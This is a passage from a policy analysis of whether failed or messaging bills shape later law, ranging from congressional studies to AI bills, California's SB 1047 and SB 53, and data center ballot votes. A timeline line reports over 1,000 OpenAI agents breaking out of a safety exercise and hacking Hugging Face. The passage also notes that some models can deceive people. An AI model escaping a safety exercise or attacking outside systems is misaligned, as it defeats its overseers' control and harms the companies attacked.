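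Late in George W. Bush's presidency, Democrats brought the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act to a vote, which would give workers more time to sue over unequal pay. The bill couldn't become law then, but it was one of the first Obama signed.

When the article came out in the summer of 2020, House Democrats had just passed a police reform bill that couldn't get through the Republican Senate. Gelman predicted that the bill would have a much better chance in 2021 because they had voted on it in 2020, and almost no chance if they had waited. The article added that most bills that start out doomed never pass.

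Democrats won the presidency and kept the House that November, and two runoff elections in January 2021 gave them control of the Senate. The House passed the policing bill again in 2021, but the Senate did not pass it. The House had also passed a plan to lower drug prices in December 2019, and in 2022 Congress enacted a narrower version that let Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that failed federal proposals often pass later in a weaker form.

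It is hard to tell how much the early votes contributed, because leaders probably give floor time to the ideas their party likes best, and the party would try to pass many of those after winning an election anyway. An AI bill that neither party has adopted also lacks what most helped the bills Gelman studied, a large party waiting to take power and pass them.

### Matching failed bills to later laws

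Even if a bill dies, another legislator can copy part of it. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) looks for such borrowing with a method developed for comparing genetic sequences. Its main example is the Affordable Care Act. It is hard to tell from the act's official history where its contents came from, because Senate leaders took a six-page House bill about mortgages for military personnel and replaced its text with 906 pages on health care.

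The method had four steps:

1. They divided every version of every bill from 2009 and 2010 into sections. This gave them 119,704 sections and about 7.2 billion possible pairs.
2. They kept the 1.6 million or so pairs that had at least five ten-word sequences in common.
3. For each pair, a program found passages that were nearly the same and scored their similarity.
4. They removed boilerplate, such as routine orders to write a report, and kept high-scoring passages with words like "shall" or "may", which usually give somebody a legal duty or power.

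The score in the third step allows for small edits:

score = 2 × matching characters − mismatched characters − 5 × gaps − 0.5 × characters in gaps

A gap is text that appears in only one of the two passages. Suppose two passages share 600 characters, but one contains an extra phrase of 40 characters. The score is 1,200 − 5 − 20 = 1,175. The researchers derived a cutoff of 1,046 from 3,400 examples they had sorted by hand, so the program would treat these passages as the same policy idea. An exact copy would reach the cutoff at about 520 characters, or around 90 words.

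One of the matches was a rule that employers must give nursing mothers breaks and a private place, other than a bathroom, to express milk. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced identical bills containing this rule in June 2009. Merkley's never got out of committee, but nearly the same words appear in the Affordable Care Act. There is little doubt about the source here, since Maloney's website credits the provision to their bill.

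Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills from the same Congress, and only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the 204, although every Republican opposed the Act. Senator Charles Grassley, for instance, had worked for years on rules to make nursing homes more open about their ownership and care. Democrats kept those rules in the Act after he announced that he would vote no.

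These numbers probably overstate the influence of dead bills. The four largest sources were earlier drafts of the same health reform, which Democratic leaders were trying to pass. In the first tests, about 35 percent of the program's matches were false alarms, mostly boilerplate, though the researchers then improved the filter. A match doesn't prove copying either, because two legislators may have taken their text from the same interest group. The method can also miss borrowed ideas that somebody rewrote from scratch, because the new text would score too low.

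### Bills that pass inside other bills

This method finds no trace of most bills in later laws. When Wilkerson and colleagues extended it to the whole 2009–2010 Congress, they found that 779 bills, about 7 percent of the 11,081 introduced, shared ideas with 136 later laws. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they left out subjects such as trade, where many bills have almost the same wording, and couldn't detect ideas that returned in a later Congress.

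*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) counts hitchhikers, which are complete bills that became law inside other bills. Over two decades, they made up about half of all the bills that became law. If a typical Congress enacts 300 bills on their own and another 300 as hitchhikers, that is still only 6 percent of the 10,000 introduced. But counting hitchhikers changes which legislators look successful, because hitchhikers are much more likely than stand-alone laws to come from the minority party or from members without leadership positions.

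Representative Sheila Jackson Lee had a reputation for talking a lot and passing little. None of the 41 bills she sponsored in 2007 and 2008 became law. But *Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece, 2024) found that text from her bills had entered other members' bills three times, and that two of those became law.

Hitchhiking has become more common. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) follows the more than 700 bills that the House sent to the Senate in each of three recent Congresses.

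| What happened to bills the House passed | 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on their own | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 8% | 12% |
| Died without any Senate action | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| Other | 9% | 3% | 4% |

All of these bills had won a majority in one chamber, but more than half still got nothing from the other. Bills that never leave committee presumably do much worse.

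Few hitchhikers can have been messaging bills, because Gelman's definition of a messaging bill excludes any bill that could have passed as part of another, and Casas Salleras and colleagues looked only for hitchhikers in the same Congress. Hitchhikers are closer to California's SB 1047, whose sponsor was trying to pass it. Casas Salleras and colleagues suggest that hitchhikers benefit from being hard to notice, because legislators can then judge them on their merits instead of by party. A campaign that introduces a bill to get publicity gives up that advantage.

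### Ideas that wait for an opening

Supporters of messaging bills often say that a proposal should be ready for when politics changes. The political scientist John Kingdon made the best-known version of this argument in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy.

Kingdon described three "streams" that develop mostly independently: problems that officials notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and political events such as elections and changes in public mood. Occasionally a crisis or a new government opens a "policy window", during which advocates can attach a solution to a problem. Windows often close quickly, so officials tend to choose from solutions that already exist. Advocates therefore have to spend years beforehand getting people used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening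 up".

The American car safety law of 1966 fits this account. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a safety bill that died in committee despite 12 cosponsors. Early the next year, the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, was looking for an issue to champion. He introduced a bill with much of the same language, and it became law. Between the two bills, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an exposé of the car industry that brought the subject far more publicity than Ribicoff's bill had.

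Some ideas take much longer to become law. In 1993, Republican bills offered as alternatives to President Clinton's health plan included a requirement to buy health insurance. Massachusetts adopted the requirement in 2006 under a Republican governor, and Democrats put it in the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

Such stories can't test Kingdon's theory, because they begin with ideas that succeeded. A researcher would need a list of the proposals circulating just before an unexpected event, such as a serious accident, including those nobody used. If having a bill ready matters, ideas that legislators had already introduced as bills should become law more often than equally popular ideas that existed only in reports and speeches.

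Gelman's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* provides a partial test by tracing the ideas in seven landmark laws back to their first appearance in a bill. Ideas that had waited in Congress had usually waited only a few years. About 15 percent of the ideas entered so late in the process that their sponsors couldn't be identified. Congress apparently doesn't often reuse very old text, though the study might have missed old ideas that had been reworded. Details about AI go out of date quickly, so a bill written ten years early would probably need redrafting anyway.

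In *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, González-Aller (2018) found that House bills from 1979 to 2015 were less likely to succeed if they were introduced in more than one Congress. Bills that pass the first time don't need a second attempt, so this doesn't mean that persistence hurts. González-Aller also found that the Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses, which repeatedly reintroduced a bill on health inequality from 2003 onward, had motives beyond passing it.

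### When a proposal becomes a party label

The Green New Deal got far more attention than most messaging measures, going from obscure to nationally prominent in about four months. *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compared surveys from December 2018 and April 2019. Republicans had become much more familiar with the proposal and much more opposed to it, and those who had heard "a lot" about it were especially hostile. Support among Democrats stayed high.

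The Green New Deal started with support from both parties, according to Courthouse News. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson et al., 2019) treated the proposal's sudden rise as a natural experiment. It found that the loss of Republican support was associated with growing familiarity with the proposal and with watching or reading conservative media.

By the fall of 2019, Democrats and Republicans were divided over the Green New Deal, though few expected it to pass. In a poll reported in Bucknell Institute for Public Policy's *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal* (2019), 65 percent of Democrats but only 22 percent of Republicans thought "necessary to combat climate change" described it very well. Only about a fifth of each party said the same of "a high chance of becoming law in the near future".

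The surveys can't show how much of this the resolution caused, because the whole country heard about the Green New Deal at roughly the same time, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Republicans who follow politics closely may have heard more about it and also have already been more hostile to Democratic proposals. Others may have disliked the contents once they learned what was in it.

If the name itself did the damage, it could also harm later proposals. McConnell (a researcher who studies rural support for climate policy, not the senator) notes early evidence that "Green New Deal" has become a partisan cue. Voters who react to such a cue may reject a modest bill because it reminds them of an ambitious one. This is a particular risk for AI if voters haven't yet divided over it by party, because a messaging bill sponsored by only one party could start the division.

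Recruiting sponsors from both parties might reduce that risk. Members of Congress who attract more cosponsors from the other party are more effective lawmakers. A similar pattern appears across 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*. But both findings concern success in passing bills generally, and a moderate proposal would attract both cosponsors and votes more easily than a ban.

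None of these studies isolates the effect of a messaging bill on news coverage or public opinion. The Green New Deal surveys come closest, but they can't separate the effect of the resolution from that of the activists, politicians and television hosts who were talking about it. Britain's House of Commons would allow a better test, because each session it draws names at random to decide which ordinary members get priority for their bills, many of which fail. Researchers could ask the entrants beforehand which subject they would choose, then compare coverage of the winners' subjects with coverage of the losers'.

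## AI bills that failed or face long odds

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the nearest thing so far to a messaging bill about losing control of AI. Politicians talked far more about AI risk that month, but most of the increase seems to have had other causes. California's SB 1047 shows a clearer link between a failed AI bill and a later law, but its sponsor was trying to pass it and got it to the governor's desk.

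### What the superintelligence bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, defined as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Some existing models can already deceive people, so how much this ban covers would depend heavily on how regulators interpret "precursor characteristics".

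The bill's main definition changed before the text came out. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the later wording, a system has to outperform people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The first wording might therefore have outlawed a product that was already available.

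A separate pause would begin immediately for "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's current law, and about half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

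After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

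Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some natural allies also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that the problem needed "a more measured approach".

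### What the sponsors say they want

Sanders and Casar present the bill as one they want Congress to pass, so by their own account it isn't a deliberately losing campaign. But Sanders has been open about also wanting attention for the issue. In an earlier op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he complained that AI was getting "far too little discussion in Congress, the media and within the general population". These are roughly what political scientists call the policy, media and public agendas.

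When the text came out, Sanders said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," as Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Casar had earlier called on Democrats to become "AI populists", according to Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. Axios also expected little legislation. In August, its article *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) told readers to look for "messaging bills and public pressure campaigns" instead.

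### Whether candidates started talking

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) provides a baseline for Sanders's demand. In August, before the announcement, reporters asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported his earlier call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, and about half didn't reply. Former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel came closest to criticizing it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

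A month later, several of the same people had published plans or given speeches on AI risk, but the order of events makes it hard to credit the bill for this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | News emerges that over 1,000 OpenAI agents had broken out of a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Employees of AI companies ask the US government to help pace AI development. |
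| August 10 | Sanders asks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill. OpenAI releases Astra. |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". |
| September 9 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs two AI safety bills. |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown. |
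| September 13 | Pete Buttigieg says on television that AI threatens humanity. |
| September 17–22 | Governors Josh Shapiro, Newsom and Wes Moore announce further steps. |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar release the text of their bill. |

Most of the candidates had spoken before anyone could read the bill, so it could have influenced them only through its announcement on September 3. Coxon's resignation is a much more likely cause of their statements. Beeton (2026) reports in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* that the resignation post got 176 million views, and that within a day at least 22 elected officials, including five possible presidential candidates, had called for legislation in response. By contrast, news reports on the bill's release named no sponsors besides its two authors. A petition for the bill, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence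 Act*, had 1,309 signatures the day before the release.

The candidates' proposals are also weak evidence of borrowing. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI agency and criminal penalties six days after Sanders and Casar had announced a bill containing both. But Khanna modeled the agency on those for nuclear power and aviation, an idea that AI researchers and politicians had discussed for years. Buttigieg made the same comparison, and neither he nor Khanna asked for a ban. The proposed ban may have made strict regulation look moderate, but it is equally possible that frightened politicians chose the most familiar kind of safety rule.

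The bill did little to prompt the industry's calls for restraint either. The March announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Anthropic's leader, Dario Amodei, saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. By early August, more than 1,200 employees had signed the letter on pacing, and OpenAI had chosen to slow Astra's release. The influence probably ran mostly the other way, since the announcement cited the security incidents and the companies' own promises to stop if their technology became unsafe.

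Polls from these months can't show the bill's effect, because pollsters mostly asked about subjects other than superintelligence. Cappelletti cites a survey in which 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. On Election Day, 42 percent of registered voters called limits on data center construction very important or their most important issue, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). To estimate the bill's effect, pollsters would have had to ask the same people about superintelligence on September 2, 7 and 10, which would have let them separate the effect of the announcement from that of the resignation.

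The November elections improved the bill's chances of a hearing. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But the current bill expires with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it. President Donald Trump could also veto it. He dismissed the September warnings as a "HOAX" (Colvin, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, 2026).

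### The data center moratorium

Sanders had already tried something similar with data centers. In late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to call for a national moratorium on building them. On March 25, 2026, he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez led the House version. The Senate sent its bill to the commerce committee. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Sanders again complained that AI was getting "far too little serious discussion" in Washington.

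Most Democrats who gave an opinion rejected the idea at first. Some called it "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. But by August, Axios found candidates from both parties supporting pauses in their own states, including the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, and the Democratic nominee for governor in Ohio. New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and Khanna had changed his position to support a pause in three states.

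This is the best evidence that a hopeless AI bill shifted the agenda, and Axios treats it as a sign of Sanders's influence. But we would see the same thing if Sanders had only noticed early where opinion was going, like the campaigners who chose the growing towns in the leaf-blower example. Voters turned sharply against data centers over the same period. In a Fox News poll that Axios cites, 70 percent opposed having one built in their community. Opposition that strong could lead politicians to support a pause without Sanders suggesting it.

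Sanders may have helped make the word "moratorium" respectable, but the terms of the later pauses also suggest that little of the federal bill's concern with dangerous AI spread with it. The bill, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would stop construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium. Sanders was using data centers to force a decision on AI itself. New York's pause and the one proposed in Michigan last a year and have no such condition, and governors have talked mainly about electricity costs and local consent.

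At least the early ridicule did no obvious lasting harm. Although their colleagues had called the idea idiocy, politicians adopted a version of it within months, once voters wanted one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, sponsored SB 1047 to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins. OpenAI and other companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest models, even though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

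Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's transparency provisions but dropped most of its direct controls.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Large developers publish one and follow it | Survived |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report dangers | Similar protection | Survived |
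| Public computing cluster | Plan for "CalCompute" | Plan for "CalCompute" | Survived |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of a model's training computation for a first serious violation, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Weakened |
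| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such rule | Disappeared |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such rule | Disappeared |
| Cloud providers | Check customers who buy enough computation to train a large model | No such rule | Disappeared |
| Regulator | New state board for frontier models | No such board | Disappeared |

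Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The link between SB 1047 and SB 53 is unusually easy to follow. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that experts including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would help the state design better rules. Their report came out in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute until July, when he added the transparency rules. Newsom's office said that SB 53 built on the experts' report. Anthropic endorsed the bill and compared its disclosure rules favorably with the previous year's technical mandates. Wiener had said after the veto that the debate over SB 1047 had advanced AI safety internationally and pushed companies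 to specify which protections they would accept.

All these people had reasons to tell the story this way. It let Newsom present his veto as the start of something better and Wiener present his defeat as progress. Still, without SB 1047, the expert group probably wouldn't have been formed when it was. California might have passed a transparency law anyway. Leading AI companies had already promised, before the veto, to publish safety plans, and New York enacted its own frontier AI law in December 2025 without an earlier veto. But New York's legislators had learned from SB 1047, so their law isn't independent evidence.

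Two of the missing controls have since returned in some form. According to Beeton, the bills Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, concern independent assessments and audits of AI models. Colvin reports that nine days later Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight and "kill switches". California's legislature normally finishes by August 31 in election years, so it must have passed the bills before Coxon's resignation and the announcement of the superintelligence ban. Those events could have affected only how eagerly Newsom signed and publicized the bills.

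SB 1047 is weak evidence about bills that are meant to fail. Newsom had to respond because a popular bill was on his desk, and he had reason to offer an alternative because the legislature could easily have sent him another bill. In the bargaining model's terms, the chance of passing was high. A bill that dies in committee doesn't put anyone under that pressure. Wiener had also spent months softening SB 1047 to win votes, which produced workable text for the expert group and the next bill. The sponsor of a messaging bill has no need to make such compromises.

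So the case supports a narrower strategy of trying hard to pass a moderate bill and coming back with a milder one if it fails. The veto was still a considerable setback, because two years later California was still restoring controls that legislators had approved in 2024.

### Milder federal proposals

If the superintelligence ban works like a Swiss initiative, we would expect Congress or the industry to respond with a milder alternative. Several exist, but most seem to have arisen for other reasons.

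A bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, appeared on the same day as the ban and relies on voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams. Its sponsors can't have written it in a day, so both bills were probably responses to the same incidents. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, already contained a legal definition of superintelligence, according to a CongressDocket summary. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it would fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, despite support from both parties.

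Another alternative, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, resembles SB 53. Its summary, *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, lists terms the draft defines, including "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident". SB 53 defines all three, while SB 1047 used different terms. The offices of Rep. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Obernolte, a California Republican, both published the summary. Shared terms don't prove copying, but if Congress passes a frontier AI law, its wording may come from SB 53, the California bill that became law.

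Anthropic has offered two more proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, but he opposes a general pause. A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws.

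An industry that feared a ban might well act this way, offering weaker federal rules that would also replace stricter state ones. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year before the ban was proposed, and a company that expects new laws has reason to help write them regardless of what Sanders does. State laws that have already passed are also a more immediate worry for the industry than a bill with two sponsors.

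### The case against sweeping bills

Critics of bans fear that such proposals will make AI safety a left-wing cause. Sanders and Casar, who lead the progressive wing in Congress, call the AI companies "oligarchs". Nineteen of the 22 politicians who answered Coxon were Democrats. Vice President JD Vance said in September that the AI companies' requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". If Republicans come to see every AI safety rule as Sanders's project, they may oppose even Hawley's proposals, much as Republican hostility to the Green New Deal rose with familiarity.

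So far, though, the division seems to have come from elsewhere. Vance and Trump were reacting to warnings from the heads of AI companies, and Vance had attacked heavy regulation of AI in a speech in Paris in February 2025. AI also divides the parties less neatly than most issues do. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Republican candidates have backed pauses on data centers.

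Critics also worry that an extreme proposal discredits milder rules by association. Opponents of an audit requirement could call it the first step toward prison terms for programmers, and the bill's low threshold for "advanced" AI makes that argument easier. Supporters of a ban can reply that SB 1047 applied only to the most expensive models and still met fierce opposition. Newsom, who has presidential ambitions, signed the audit bills six days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so the announcement evidently didn't deter him.

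These are early signs, and few Americans had probably heard of the bill yet. The new Congress will be a better test. If Hawley abandons the evaluation bill after more Democrats sign on to the ban, the critics will have a stronger case.

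## Ballot measures on AI and data centers

No state or country appears to have voted on pausing advanced AI or scheduled such a vote. The closest attempt was a California initiative that its sponsor withdrew within weeks of getting permission to collect signatures. Americans have voted on dozens of local data center measures, almost always against the industry, but mostly because of electricity bills and land use rather than dangerous AI. Sponsors of an initiative to pause AI would probably do better with a narrower measure that could win.

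### The AI Safety Commission initiative

By December 2025, five initiatives on AI had been filed in California, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. Two came from Alexander Oldham, a Bay Area resident with no political campaign experience. One of his would have created an AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members.

The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) gives the official summary of an initiative that would have required certain large AI companies to submit safety plans covering dangers such as job losses and loss of human control. The companies would also have had to notify a commission before making their systems more capable, and the commission could have limited those capability increases if a company's plan was inadequate. A strict commission could have used this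 power to impose a pause, much as California's nuclear waste condition became a ban on new reactors.

Oldham filed the proposal on December 1, got permission to collect signatures in early February and withdrew it on February 26, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. In an interview summarized by SFist (2026), he blamed the withdrawal on pressure from OpenAI after news that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. He said he had written the proposals himself, with legal help from chatbots.

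He probably could not have afforded to reach the ballot anyway. At the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, it would have cost about $8.2 million. Another of the five initiatives would have let a state board reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Its sponsors published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires for funds.

Most California initiatives never reach the ballot. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) report in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that sponsors have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began in 1911. About 19 percent reached the ballot and 35 percent of those passed, so roughly one in 15 became law. A group that files an initiative for publicity but can't pay for signatures gets neither a vote nor the official response that a qualified Swiss initiative guarantees.

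### The fight over children and chatbots

Two of California's other AI initiatives were about children. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He signed a narrower bill, SB 243, instead. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored AB 1064, soon filed an initiative that reused much of the bill's text. OpenAI responded with a rival initiative in December.

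| Proposal | Main contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if harm is foreseeable | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media's initiative | Bans on harmful chatbots, safety audits, a school phone ban and damages of up to $1 million per child, or more if actual losses were high | Merged in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's initiative | Chatbots must tell minors they are AI, and developers must have procedures for dealing with self-harm | Merged in January 2026 |
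| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Age checks, audits and limits on emotional manipulation, but no school phone ban or new right to sue | Legislators acted first |
| SB 1119 | Time limits for minors, safety plans, alerts to parents and possible liability for companies | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

*The contents of the first two proposals come from MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.*

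Each of the competing initiatives contained a clause that would have cancelled it if the other got more votes. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure without persuading anyone to vote against it. CalMatters reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law. In a statement from his office, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, accused the company of using the language of his law to "freeze" later rules.

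OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure on January 9. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to anonymous sources in a report republished by MEXC. CalMatters wrote that the measure would have changed the state constitution, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* says it would have changed only state law. A constitutional amendment would have needed more signatures, costing about $13 million at the 2024 price.

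Some child-safety advocates thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely because it limited families' ability to sue and let a company write its own rules. A critic quoted by LAist worried that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to strengthen the rules later.

The legislature then passed SB 1119 in late August. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Legislators narrowed families' right to sue a few days before the bill passed, according to Gizmodo. The law still seems to go further on liability than the joint initiative did.

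OpenAI seems to have made this concession because of the threat of a vote. Its lobbyists had opposed the 2025 bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, but a year later the company backed a related law and said the law built on work for the joint initiative. The threat was also believable, since 72 to 79 percent of respondents in a poll cited by MultiState thought AI companies should be liable for various kinds of chatbot advice.

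But legislators might have passed the law anyway. After its bill failed in 2025, Common Sense Media promised in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* to bring back a stronger one the next year. Families were also suing OpenAI over teenage suicides, which gave legislators a reason to act and the company a reason to look cooperative. Even if the initiative did force the concession, its sponsors had a real chance of winning, so the case is weak evidence about deliberately losing campaigns.

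### What voters decided about data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by type.

| Type of measure | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| **Voters approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
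| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote required for certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| **Voters rejected** | | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
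| Rezoning or approval of a particular site | 5 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota |

The industry's only win, in the last row, was in the small city of Harwood, where the proposed review covered other industrial projects as well as data centers.

Many of the results weren't close. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists five Ohio communities where restrictions passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, also removed their mayor and two city commissioners for backing a Meta data center, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

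Nothing suggests that these campaigns needed earlier defeats to prepare the public. Voters had also favored limits in all six data center votes held earlier in 2026. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require public approval for large tax-incentive districts.

The threat of a vote sometimes had an effect on its own. MultiState reports that the proposed ban in Monterey Park, California, discouraged construction while it was pending. In Mason, Michigan, residents collected signatures against a data center ordinance they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it instead of holding a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same rules again at its next meeting, so the petition may have achieved little.

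The record of 40 out of 41 also leaves out campaigns that never reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* mentions one in Joplin, Missouri, that collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures it needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. Ohio campaigners proposed a statewide ban on data centers using more than 25 megawatts, for which they needed 413,487 signatures by July, while opponents of a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed only 1,122.

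### Why these votes say little about an AI pause

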